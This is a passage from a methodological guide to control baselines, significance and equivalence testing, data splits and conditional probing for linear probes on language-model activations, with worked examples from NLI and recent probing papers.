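The method comes from work on natural language inference, the task in the SNLI dataset. A classifier receives a premise, such as "Two dogs are running through a field", and a hypothesis, such as "The pets are sitting on a couch", and has to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The answer should depend on both sentences, so a classifier that receives only the hypothesis should do no better than one that always gives the most common label.

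Two groups found in 2018 that a classifier given only the hypothesis often does much better than always giving the most common label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs of the hypothesis. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, where always giving the most common label scores 34.3%. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a more varied dataset, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, against about 35% for the most common label. The cues came from how crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. They saw a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label, and they often used "nobody" or "sleeping" for a contradiction, or added a purpose for a neutral sentence. Because every premise came with all three labels, the premise alone could not predict the answer, so SNLI was balanced across premises but not across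 hypotheses.

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested a hypothesis-only neural network on ten datasets and found similar figures, 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MultiNLI. On a dataset about the roles that people and things play in an event, the hypothesis-only model scored 86.6%, compared with 80.6% for the best published model that used both sentences.

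On four of the ten datasets, the hypothesis-only model gave the most common label every time, so its accuracy exactly matched the majority baseline. These datasets may still contain cues that the model had too little data to learn, since they are the four smallest, with between about 3,400 and 10,000 examples each. One of them is SICK, for which Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that negation and other word-level features are highly predictive.

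Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, tested question-answering datasets with only the question and with only the passage, much as the entity-only and context-only controls test each part separately. On 14 of the 20 tasks in bAbI, a set of short artificial stories, models given only the passage got more than half the answers right and sometimes matched the full model. Two other datasets, SQuAD and CNN, were harder to answer from one part alone. Researchers still train models on one part of the input. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) trains a hypothesis-only model to find such cues, then tries to keep them out of the main model.

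### Does the dataset leak, or does the probe use the leak?

Training a new classifier on partial input shows whether the dataset leaks the label, but not whether a classifier trained on the full input uses that leak. Gururangan and colleagues tried to find out by dividing the test examples into easy ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full-input models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis. But a model that used only those cues would do badly on the hard examples, so the 72.7% suggests that the model also used the premise.

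In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested more directly whether full-input models ignore the context. They took examples that a partial-input model had labelled correctly and edited the context so that the correct label changed. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would have kept its old answer. The full-input models used the new context, even where the hypothesis contained a strong cue. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) repeated the comparison on more tasks and datasets and found that full-input models sometimes rely on the cue, depending on the task and the data.

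The same distinction applies to probes. If the entity-only control scores 80%, the full-input probe could have used the animal's name, but it may have used the state instead if that was easier to read. An experimenter can test what the full-input probe relies on by applying it to partial texts without retraining. But the probe wasn't trained on partial texts, so the results can be misleading. Suppose a probe gives every fish a score of 1.39 and every hamster −1.39, as in the earlier example, and shortening the text happens to raise every score by 2. Fish then get 3.39 and hamsters 0.61. The probe classifies every animal as in danger and scores 50%, as if it ignored the name, even though its scores depend only on the name.

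On a crossed dataset, the probe's accuracy on the entity alone doesn't show how much it relies on the entity's name. If the partial text is just "The fish is", the probe gives the same answer for every fish. Half the fish are in danger, so the accuracy is 50% however much the probe relies on the name. The experimenter should instead compare the probe's average scores for fish and hamsters.

Keeping the text whole and changing one part of it is usually better. *Legible Failures* (2026) does this with texts that assign an obligation to each of K entities and then ask about one of them. It keeps the assignments fixed and asks about each entity in turn. A probe that used only the assignments, for instance by picking the most recent obligation, would give the same answer every time and be right once in K. The probes did better than that on 15 of 16 models, by 37 percentage points on average across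 models. The exception was Pythia-410M, a small model. The test shows that the probes on the other 15 models use the entity in the question, and it requires no unnatural input or second probe.

Another approach is to put partial inputs into the training data. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) trained probes on a vision-language model to report the colour of a node marked A in a diagram. From some image patches, the probes scored 100% by reading the local colour without determining whether the node was A. The researchers added diagrams with no node A to the training data and labelled them "not applicable". This discourages the shortcut, but the experimenter still has to test whether the probe uses it.

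### Controls in recent state probes

Researchers rarely report both controls for published state probes. More often, they design the dataset so that either the entity or the context is uninformative alone, then compare the probe with the best accuracy the other could give. *Decodable In-Context State* draws new entities and obligations for every text, so the entity's name carries no information about its obligation. Guessing among all 25 possible obligations would be right 4% of the time, but a probe that detects which K obligations appear in the text can reach 1/K by guessing among them, or 20% if there are five. The right baseline is 1/K, because the context alone is enough to reach it.

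*Whack a mole with a broken hammer*, a forum post about a small Qwen model, compares a probe with methods that ignore the order of events. The model reads a list of login events, and the probe predicts the resulting state of the account. In tests where only the order determined the state, the probe scored 80.8%, while no method that ignores the order could score more than 60.4%. This limit is stronger than a trained control because it doesn't depend on how well anyone trained a second probe. However, the probe failed at counting, and could not distinguish an account with two failed logins from one locked after a third.

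*Before the Choice* shows why one control is not enough. It tests whether a model's activations at the moment of a decision contain information about the option that the model will not choose. The probe combined these activations with a vector for each option. It stayed near chance when the vectors carried no context, but reached about 0.96 on one target when they were taken from where each option appeared in the text. This score does not establish that the decision activations contain the information, because another control, which received the contextual vectors and the chosen letter but not the decision activations, scored 1.00 in some settings. When there are only two options, knowing the chosen one is enough to identify the other.

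The table shows how to interpret the two controls when the full-input probe is clearly above chance. How close to 50% a control has to be depends mainly on the number of independent test items.

| Entity-only control | Context-only control | What the experimenter may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| At chance | At chance | The controls found no cue in either part alone. The full-input probe probably uses something that depends on both, which may be the state or another feature of the combination, such as sentence length. |
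| Above chance | At chance | The entity predicts the label, as in the earlier dataset. The full-input score should be compared with the entity-only score and not with 50%. If the two are about equal, the probe may be reading only the entity. |
| At chance | Above chance | The context predicts the label, for instance because one place is dangerous for every animal. If the full-input probe does no better than this control, it may be ignoring the entity. |
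| Above chance | Above chance | Both parts leak. A full-input score above both controls is still not evidence of the state, because the probe may be adding the two cues together. The right comparison is a classifier that can only add them. |

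## Deciding whether a probe is at chance

A control rarely scores exactly 50%. If the entity-only control gets 54% of 200 test sentences right, the experimenter has to decide whether the animal's name leaks the label or the extra 4 points are luck. This decision requires a correct chance level and an estimate of the sampling error. Some common ways of choosing a layer or splitting the data can also raise or lower the score of a probe that has no information about the label.

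### What a probe without information would score

With M equally common labels, the chance level is 1/M. When the labels are unbalanced, it is the share of the most common label. If 70% of the sentences are safe, a probe that always answers "safe" scores 70%. Answering "safe" at random 70% of the time would score 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%, so a probe at 65% beats this random guessing but not the constant answer. An experimenter can avoid this problem by reporting the average of the accuracy on dangerous sentences and the accuracy on safe ones, which is 50% for any probe that ignores its input.

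When a text mentions K of the possible answers, the stricter baseline of 1/K applies, because a probe can guess among those K. If K varies, the experimenter should average 1/K over the texts. For example, if half the texts mention two boxes and half mention five, the baseline is (1/2 + 1/5) / 2 = 35%, whereas using the average K of 3.5 would give 29%. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a similar calculation for a probe that picks one answer from a group, using the number of correct answers in each group to calculate how often a random pick would be correct.

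The 1/K baseline also assumes that every mentioned option is equally likely to be right. If the ball is in the last-mentioned box in half of the texts, a probe can score 50% by always choosing that box.

### Sampling error

For a probe with true accuracy p and n independent test items, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a probe's accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true accuracy and n is the number of test items. With p = 0.5 and n = 200, it is 3.5 percentage points. About 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy, so a probe at chance will usually score between 43% and 57%, and a control score of 54% is consistent with chance. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 2 points requires 0.25 × (1.96 / 0.02)² test items, or about 2,400.

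Sentences about the same animal are not independent, because a probe that misreads "gerbil" may get all the gerbil sentences wrong. If each animal appears in m test sentences, the effective number of items is roughly

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the probe's successes on two sentences about the same animal. Take 200 sentences about 20 animals, ten for each. With ρ = 0.1, they are worth about 105 independent items, and the interval widens from 6.9 to 9.6 points either way. With ρ = 1, they are worth 20 items and the interval is 22 points either way.

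ρ is usually unknown, but a bootstrap over entities takes it into account. The experimenter draws 20 animals at random with replacement, computes the accuracy on all their sentences, repeats this several thousand times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* resamples questions instead of answers for the same reason. The correction makes little difference if entities rarely repeat. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, 67 positive examples came from 63 people, and one interval for the AUROC was 0.866 to 0.939 with the correction and 0.863 to 0.940 without it.

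Repeating the random split does not add test items. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) trained probes to predict whether a 4-billion-parameter model would solve a programming task, and reported an AUROC of 0.881 ± 0.008 over 50 random splits of 444 tasks. The ±0.008 measures how much the average depends on the choice of splits. By a common approximation, a new sample of 444 tasks could move the result by about 0.035 either way.

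### Why "not significantly above chance" is not enough

If a control's true accuracy is 55%, the dataset has a small leak. With 200 test items, the measured accuracy will still fall between 43% and 57% about 70% of the time, which is not significantly different from chance. A smaller test set makes this more likely, so an experimenter who treats a non-significant result as a pass can pass almost any dataset by using too few test items. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which compares compressed models with the originals, ruled out treating a non-significant result as a pass before running its tests.

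An equivalence test requires evidence that the control is at chance. The experimenter first states a margin δ, the largest deviation from chance that is too small to matter. To conclude that the control is at chance, the experimenter must then reject two hypotheses, that the true accuracy is at least 50% + δ and that it is at most 50% − δ. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) shows that rejecting both at the 5% level is the same as finding that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between 50% − δ and 50% + δ. The table applies this test to invented control results, with a margin of 5 percentage points.

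| Test items | Accuracy | 95% interval | Significantly different from 50%? | 90% interval | At chance, within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 53% | 46.1% to 59.9% | No | 47.2% to 58.8% | Not shown |
| 1,000 | 51% | 47.9% to 54.1% | No | 48.4% to 53.6% | Yes |
| 1,000 | 57% | 53.9% to 60.1% | Yes | 54.4% to 59.6% | Not shown |
| 10,000 | 51.5% | 50.5% to 52.5% | Yes | 50.7% to 52.3% | Yes |

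The result in the last row is significantly above chance, but also equivalent to chance within the 5-point margin. The dataset has a real leak, but it raises the score by less than 5 points. That margin is reasonable if the full-input probe scores 95%, but not if it scores 58%.

With 200 items, the test cannot pass at this margin even if the control scores exactly 50%, because the 90% interval extends 5.8 points either way. The experimenter needs about 860 independent items at a margin of 5 points, or about 5,350 at a margin of 2, for an 80% chance of passing when the control truly has no information. It's worth doing this calculation before building the test set. Knopov and Shvai describe an earlier study by Knopov that compared two training methods, with two runs of each. The average AUROCs differed by less than 0.006, but the test failed at a margin of 0.01. In their simulation, the test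 would have passed about 3% of the time with two runs per method, and an 80% chance of passing required 12 runs per method even if the methods were identical.

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, avoids choosing a margin by reporting the smallest one that the data support. For an accuracy slightly above 50%, that margin is

accuracy − 50% + 1.645 × SE

Reporting the smallest margin that the test supports keeps the experimenter from picking a convenient one, though readers still have to decide whether it is small enough. In the second row of the table, this margin is 1 + 1.645 × 1.58 = 3.6 points. Ferrara asked eight language models whether somebody had altered their internal computation, and compared their answers on altered and unaltered runs. Over 11,216 pairs of runs, the AUROC was 0.5007, and the test bounded the advantage over chance at 0.15 percentage points.

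An equivalence test can also pass because the measurement is broken. One of Ferrara's models gave the same answer in every scorable run, which makes the AUROC exactly 0.5. Ferrara therefore also fine-tuned a model to report such changes and ran the same tests on it, and its AUROC was almost 1. For the entity-only control, the corresponding check is to train a probe on the same activations to identify the animal, as described earlier.

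### Permutation tests

A permutation test estimates what a probe would score if the labels had no relation to the activations, without assuming a formula for the sampling error. *Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests* (2017) describes the general procedure. The experimenter shuffles the labels, trains and tests the probe again, and repeats this K times. If k of the shuffled runs score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

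p = (1 + k) / (K + 1)

Every shuffled run has to repeat the whole procedure, including any search for the best layer or penalty. The shuffles should also preserve the design of the dataset. If every animal has one dangerous and one safe sentence, the experimenter should randomly swap the labels within each pair, since shuffling labels across pairs would give some animals two sentences labeled dangerous. A large p-value does not show that the control is at chance.

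Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, tested whether 25 language models distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, using a probe whose direction is the difference between the average activations of the two classes. For each probing setup, they fitted 100 probes on random sets of sentences (usually 1,600 each), and built a null distribution by fitting probes the same way with shuffled labels. They counted a setup as successful only if its accuracies were significantly higher than the null accuracies and their average was at least 5% above the null average.

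The significance test had to account for many comparisons. In one experiment, Li and Kim fitted probes on each of 40 datasets and tested them on all 40, which gives 1,600 results per model and token position. If every probe were at chance, about 80 of these would still be significant at the 5% level. Li and Kim therefore used the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which keeps the probability of any false positive to at most 5%. It sorts the p-values of m tests from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

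Li and Kim based the 5% margin on positions where a probe could not succeed. In "These dogs likes to jump", the error appears at "likes", so the activation at "dogs" cannot reveal it. Probes at such positions scored between 2.62% below and 1.65% above the null, and they chose 5% as a cautious threshold. The margin probably matters more than the t-test they used to compare the two sets of accuracies, because the 100 probes share most of their data and adding more runs can make almost any small difference significant. But they designed the rule to identify successes, and a setup that fails it could still be 4% above the null. At the final token, the share of successful setups ranged from 8% for the smallest model, Pythia-14m, to 94% for Llama-3.1-8B.

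Shuffled labels may be too weak a comparison when an experimenter trains a probe on one dataset and applies it to another. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* did this with a set of 170 claims, and the probe reached an AUROC of 0.98 at the last layer. Shuffling the labels of the claims gave the lowest p-value possible with 2,000 shuffles, but that test shows only that the probe's scores are related to the labels. The two groups of claims differed in so many ways that almost any direction in the activation space separated them to some extent. The middle 95% of 1,000 random directions had AUROCs between 0.09 and 0.91. After a Holm correction over 21 layers, the probe beat random directions only at the last layer, and only for two of the three ways of drawing them.

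### Choosing the best of many layers

Suppose an experimenter tests a control at 40 layers with 200 items and reports the best result. If the control has no information and the layers are independent, the best of the 40 accuracies will average between 57% and 58%, and the chance that at least one layer lies above the 95% interval is about two in three. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real bias is smaller, but choosing the best result always favours the layer that happened to do well on the test items.

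Nested cross-validation removes the bias. For each split into training and test data, the experimenter divides the training data again, uses those inner divisions to choose the layer and the penalty, retrains the probe with those choices on all the training data, and tests it once. Di Cicco used this method to choose among eight layers. The inner search chose layer 30 in 16 of the 50 splits, layer 29 in 13, and each of the others at least twice. Since the layers differed by at most 0.005 in average validation AUROC, choosing the best one on the test data would have made little difference.

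Other measurements of the bias are also small. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) compared the best of 12 layers with a layer chosen on other data, and found that accuracy differed by 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points, depending on the task. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared nested cross-validation with a fixed setting and found a bias of +0.005 in AUROC on one model and −0.026 on another, both within the variation between folds. These biases would hardly affect a probe that scores 90%, but in a control, a bias of 1.9 points would account for nearly all of a 2-point margin.

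An experimenter who wants to report every layer can include the search for the best layer in a permutation test. For each shuffle of the labels, the experimenter records the highest score across layers, then compares the highest score on the real labels with those.

### Accuracies below chance

A score far below 50% looks impossible for a probe without information, but an ordinary random split can produce one. Suppose each entity occurs twice, once with each label, and the experimenter assigns 80% of the rows at random to training and 20% to testing. A probe that memorises entities will give each test row the label it saw with that entity in training. For 80% of the test rows, the other row about the same entity is in the training set with the opposite label, so the probe is wrong. For the remaining 20%, both rows are in the test set, and the probe gets one of the two right. The expected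 accuracy is

0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%

More rows per entity weaken the effect but do not remove it. The crossed dataset has 100 sentences about fish, and the fish is in danger in half of them. If the training set gets 42 danger sentences and 38 safe ones, the test set gets 8 danger sentences and 12 safe ones. A probe that uses only the name learns to predict danger for fish, so it scores 40% on the test fish sentences. Averaged over random splits with 80 fish sentences in training and 20 in testing, such a probe scores about 42%. This downward bias can cancel a real leak, so a control that should have scored 58% might score 50% and appear to pass.

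In 2024, a researcher found that some probes scored below 50% on a copy of Llama-2-13B with shuffled weights, which served as a comparison for an experiment on how the model combines features. The data were 1,500 statements about the locations of cities, such as "The city of Chicago is in Madagascar", and their 1,500 negations, such as "The city of Chicago is not in Madagascar", which have the opposite truth values. The researcher trained the probes on a random 80% of each set and tested them on the rest.

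Readers objected that a properly trained probe should do no worse than always guessing the most common label. That is true on average when the training and test data are independent samples, but here the two sets were parts of one small, exactly balanced collection. If more than half of the training statements about India are true, more than half of the remaining ones must be false. The probe could easily memorise such chance imbalances because it had 5,120 weights and only 2,400 training statements. The researcher accepted this explanation. One reader suggested drawing both sets with replacement from the full collection, which removes the opposite imbalance but allows the same statement to appear in both sets.

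The effect has also led to a mistaken conclusion about what a model represents. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) trained a probe to predict whether people had preferred a chatbot's reply to an alternative. The probe received one reply at a time and scored 21.75%. In the first version of the paper, Kirin took this as evidence that the model stores preference as a comparison between two replies rather than as a property of each reply. But the two replies in a pair followed the same conversation and had opposite labels, and the random split had separated them between the training and test sets. With each pair kept together, the corrected probe scored 54.9%, and Kirin withdrew the claim.

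### The same warning from neuroimaging

Neuroscientists who train classifiers on brain scans have the same problem. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart et al., 2017) gives an example with four runs, each with one trial of condition A and one of condition B. A comes first in two runs and B in the other two, so the order is balanced. In this example, the condition has no effect, and the scanner measures 10 in the first trial of each run and 20 in the second. Both conditions therefore average 15, and a t-test correctly finds no difference.

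A classifier tested on each run after training on the others has an accuracy of 0%. If the experimenter leaves out a run in which A came first, the training values are 10, 20 and 20 for A and 20, 10 and 10 for B, so the classifier learns to label high values as A. In the test run, A is 10 and B is 20, so the classifier mislabels both. It also mislabels both values when any other run is left out.

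The design was balanced over the whole dataset, but not within each training set. Choosing the order at random for each run returns the average accuracy to 50%, but individual experiments then score 0%, 75% or 100%. Görgen and colleagues get exactly 50% every time by leaving out two runs at once, one with each order.

They recommend running the same analysis on the design variables. For a probing dataset, the experimenter would replace each activation vector with a code for the animal, such as 1 for fish and −1 for hamster, then train and test a probe on those codes with the usual split. On a crossed dataset, the probe's accuracy should be 50%. If it is lower, the split is causing the problem. The check takes seconds and doesn't require running the model.

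### Splitting by entity

Keeping all the rows about an entity on one side of the split removes the effect. The probe is then tested only on entities it wasn't trained on, so memorised names don't help or hurt it. A probe that receives only the name predicts the same label for both rows of a test entity and gets exactly one right, so its accuracy is 50%. Holding out entities also tests whether the full-input probe generalises to new ones.

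However, the split must keep the contexts balanced. Suppose the experimenter holds out only the gerbil from the dataset with four animals and four places. The training set then has the carp and the goldfish, which are in danger on the path, and the hamster, which is safe there. A context-only probe learns that the path is dangerous and the pond is safe. Both are wrong for the gerbil, so the control scores 0%. Holding out the carp as well keeps every place balanced in both the training and test sets, and the score returns to 50%.

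With only fish and hamsters, the experimenter can't split by entity, because each side would contain a single animal. The experimenter can instead split each cell in the same proportion, for instance with 40 of its 50 sentences in training and 10 in testing. This balances the animals and places exactly on each side, though the full-input probe is trained on every combination.

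## When a control stays above chance

Natural data often cannot be balanced. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, trained probes on 22 language models to grade the evidence behind clinical claims. Of the 20,611 graded claims, only 7 were true with weak evidence, and only 19 were false with weak evidence. Most of the other weakly supported claims came from single trials, so their truth was uncertain. A dataset with equal numbers of true and false claims with strong and weak evidence would have only 28 claims. The probes reached a median AUROC of 0.718, and Tayebi Arasteh concluded that the signal came largely from the wording of the claims.

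An experimenter can still learn from unbalanced data. In the earlier dataset, where 80% of the fish are in danger, the animal's name provides 0.28 bits of the 1 bit needed to determine the state. The other 0.72 bits have to come from combining the name with the place, and the experimenter can measure how much of those 0.72 bits the activations provide.

### Why subtracting the control's accuracy misleads

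Researchers often subtract the control's accuracy from the probe's. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports the probe's accuracy at its best layer minus the strongest baseline's, and counts the probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats every baseline. But this difference does not measure how much the activations add to the baseline.

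Suppose a model represents danger only in sentences about the pond. One number in its activations is +1 for a hamster in the pond, −1 for a fish in the pond and 0 for any animal on the path, and the other numbers carry no information. On the earlier dataset, a probe gets the 40 pond sentences right and has to guess on the 160 path sentences, so it scores about 60%. The entity-only control scores 80%, so the difference is −20 points, even though the activations add information that the name doesn't provide. The 40 sentences that the probe gets right are exactly the ones the control gets wrong, and a linear classifier that receives both the name and the activations can get all 200 right.

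| What the linear classifier receives | Uncertainty left about the state | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 bit | 50% |
| The animal's name | 0.72 bits | 80% |
| The name and the place | 0.72 bits | 80% |
| The activations | 0.80 bits | 60% |
| The name and the activations | 0 bits | 100% |

Adding the place to the name doesn't help, because a linear classifier can only add their scores.

Accuracy can also make a probe look better than it is. A linear classifier that receives the name and the place could score 90% by getting three of the four combinations right and the 20 sentences about fish in the pond wrong. Logistic training doesn't produce this classifier, because its loss is higher, but a training method that maximises accuracy would. A probe that scores 90% could therefore beat the entity-only control (80%) and the context-only control (50%) even if the activations only represent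 the animal and the place separately. Measuring the loss in bits avoids this problem, because no classifier that only adds the effects of the name and the place can get below 0.72 bits.

### Measuring what the activations add

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives the baseline's information to the probe instead of subtracting the baseline's score. The method uses Xu and colleagues' (2020) theory of usable information, which counts only the information that a chosen kind of classifier can extract. Ordinary mutual information doesn't depend on how hard the information is to extract. An encrypted message has as much mutual information with its topic as the decrypted message does, although a linear classifier can't extract the topic from the encrypted one.

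Let V be the set of allowed classifiers, for example all linear probes, and let R be whatever the classifier receives. The uncertainty that remains about the state Y is the lowest average loss that any classifier f in V can reach:

H_V(Y | R) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(R)[Y]

Here f(R)[Y] is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct state. The usable information in R is the reduction in uncertainty compared with a classifier that receives nothing:

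I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

With a baseline B and activations h, the usable information that the activations add is

I_V(h → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, h)

An experimenter estimates this with two classifiers. Both receive the baseline joined to a second vector, which is all zeros for the first classifier and the activations for the second. The estimate is the first classifier's average loss on the test set minus the second's. Most software uses natural logarithms, so dividing the result by 0.693 converts it to bits.

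For the earlier dataset, the baseline is a code for the animal, such as 1 for fish and −1 for hamster, and the first classifier has a loss of 0.72 bits. If the second has a loss of 0.30 bits, the activations add 0.42 of the 0.72 bits available, or 58%. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) similarly pairs a baseline with a ceiling, the best score possible from the full input. If the place also leaks information about the label, the baseline should include codes for both the animal and the place. The measured gain then excludes anything a linear classifier could predict by adding the effects of the two.

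A classifier that receives both the baseline and the activations can ignore the baseline, so with unlimited data it does at least as well as one that receives only the activations. Conditional probing should therefore never give a smaller result than subtracting the losses. A positive difference in loss is evidence that the activations add something to the baseline, but it may understate how much.

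### Part of speech in deeper layers

Hewitt and colleagues tested the method on ELMo, an early language model with two layers above its word vectors, and on RoBERTa. The baseline was the word vector, which is the same wherever the word appears. The table gives the results for ELMo in bits.

| Property | Layer 1, subtraction | Layer 2, subtraction | Layer 1, conditional | Layer 2, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
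| Part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

With subtraction, the second layer seems to have a fifth less information about part of speech than the first, but with conditional probing it has about a tenth less. Most words have one usual part of speech, which a probe can already predict from the word vector. The second layer has lost some of that information but kept more of what the context adds, such as whether "run" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence.

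In RoBERTa, which has twelve layers, subtraction also suggested that information about part of speech decays in the later layers, but conditional probing showed that only the part already available from the word vectors decays. The rest remains usable much deeper in the network. Conditional probing made little difference for the other properties. The layers differed somewhat less in their information about grammatical relations, and the results for named entities and sentiment stayed the same.

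The sentiment row also shows that these figures are estimates. Its conditional result for layer 1 is 0.17 bits, slightly below the 0.18 from subtraction, which could not happen with perfectly trained classifiers and unlimited data. With a few hundred texts, the errors can be much larger, and the second classifier may even do worse than the first because it overfits, so each classifier needs its own regularization penalty.

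The split between training and test data also matters. If the test set contains only new animals, a code for each animal's name is useless as a baseline, because the classifier has learned no weights for the new names. But the activations can still reveal that a carp resembles a goldfish. If most fish in the data are in danger, a probe on the activations will beat the baseline by using information that the name already supplies. The model's own word vector for the animal is a better baseline, since similar animals tend to have similar vectors.

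### Classifiers that read only the text

An experimenter can't always list the parts of a text that might leak the label. A text-only baseline covers many of them at once. It is a classifier trained on the words of the input, without the probed model's activations. The usual versions differ in what they can read:

- A bag of words counts each word and ignores the order. Most studies use TF-IDF, which gives less weight to words that occur in many texts.
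- N-grams are sequences of neighbouring words or characters, so a classifier that uses them can distinguish "not good" from "good".
- A sentence embedding is a single vector that a separate neural network computes for the whole text.

It's worth trying several controls. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares probes for unsafe prompts with four classifiers, which use single words, single words and word pairs, sequences of three to five characters, or only prompt length. The classifier that used character sequences did best of the four.

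A linear probe can often use the same words as these classifiers, since *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear classifier can easily identify the input token from its activation in the earliest layers. Shuffling the labels does not show whether a probe relies on those words. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), probes for emotions scored 63.6%, and probes trained on shuffled labels scored 10.6%, close to the 10% chance level. But a TF-IDF classifier, which uses only word frequencies, scored 54.6%, only 9 points below the emotion probes.

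### Bloom's taxonomy and required capabilities

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026) trained probes to predict how demanding a question is. The labels came from Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to sort tasks into six levels, from remembering a fact to creating something new. The dataset had 188 questions at each level, 1,128 in total, taken from computer science courses and a collection of educational multiple-choice questions. The probes used the activation at the last token of the question in four language models.

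The probes reached about 90% accuracy, against a chance level of 16.7%. A TF-IDF classifier scored 73% and a classifier on sentence embeddings 62%. Many questions contain a verb that indicates the level, such as "define" for remembering or "justify" for evaluating. The probes had an error rate of about 10%, compared with 27% for the TF-IDF classifier, so they used information that the TF-IDF classifier didn't.

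The probes could still be relying on wording. They mostly confused neighbouring levels, which Raimondi and Gabbrielli take as a sign that the models represent the order of the levels. But the probes also confused "apply" with "create", which are not neighbours, and the paper suggests that this is because both kinds of question are often phrased as instructions. The check on question length also does not show that the lengths are balanced, since the differences between levels had a p-value of 0.053.

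*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) includes a test with misleading wording. Its probes predict whether a user's request to a model with access to tools needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic, and whether it changes something, as a booking does. A prediction counts as correct only if all three answers are right. Choo and colleagues trained the probes and the text classifiers on the same 1,600 requests. Much of the data consisted of groups of eight requests about the same scenario, one for each combination of answers, so that the topic would not predict the label.

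For the misleading test, a language model wrote requests whose wording suggests a wrong answer. In one, a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables, and the question is how many cables the report lists. The request already contains the number, but the title suggests that answering requires looking up live stock levels. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Classifier | Main test, 920 requests | Misleading wording, 220 requests |
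|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations | 94.0% | 60.5% |
| Bag of words with word pairs | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Word and character n-grams | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.1% | 37.3% |

The probe's lead over the best text classifier grew from 8 points on the main test to 22 on the misleading one. This is better evidence than the main test alone, because the cues that help the text classifiers on the main test lead them to wrong answers on the misleading one. But the probe also scored 34 points lower on the misleading test, so it probably relies partly on similar cues.

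On misleading requests about whether something changes, the probe scored 97%, compared with 79% for the bag of words. However, under the labelling rules this answer depends only on the verbs in the request, so "find a hotel" counts as changing nothing even if the user plans to book one. A probe could therefore do well on this question just by recognising verbs. On misleading requests for the other two questions, about outside information and processing, the probe scored 73% and 67%, compared with 65% and 56% for the best text classifiers.

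Words can also explain nearly all of a probe's success. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that probes for malicious intent fell from an AUROC of 1.0 to below 0.10 after the researchers removed the most predictive words. That is far below chance, so the probes still used something in the remaining text, but it led them to score malicious text lower than non-malicious text in most comparisons.

A text classifier sometimes does better than the probe. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) trained probes to recognise the operations in a model's written reasoning, such as breaking a problem into parts. The probes did better overall than the best text-only classifier on all three models, but the text classifier was slightly better at recognising that operation, because models tend to use stock phrases for it. The paper also controls for position by testing each fifth of the reasoning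 separately. On Qwen3-8B, the AUROC stayed between 0.916 and 0.973, so position cannot explain much of the result. Testing within groups is a simple alternative to conditional probing when the unwanted feature has only a few values.

### Excess separability

*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) combines many possible cues into one baseline and shows how that baseline can go wrong. The aim is to find out whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training. A probe is trained to separate the suspect questions from reference questions the model has not seen, but it can also succeed if the two sets differ in style or topic.

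Braun's baseline is a linear classifier with four sets of features: averaged word vectors, character n-grams, simple statistics such as length and the share of digits, and how predictable the text is to another language model. The excess separability at a layer is the probe's accuracy minus this classifier's accuracy. Braun first tested the measure on simulated activations with no trace of memorised questions, where it should give a false positive about 5% of the time.

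| Number of features in the baseline | Baseline accuracy | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 65.2% | 3% |
| 400 | 60.9% | 53% |
| 1,200 | 57.0% | 99% |

The larger baselines were less accurate because the classifier had to learn more weights from the same number of examples. The probe's accuracy didn't fall, so its apparent advantage over them grew. Conditional probing may not fully avoid this problem. If the activations contain the same cue in fewer dimensions, the second classifier can learn it more easily, and its higher accuracy will look like evidence of extra information in the activations.

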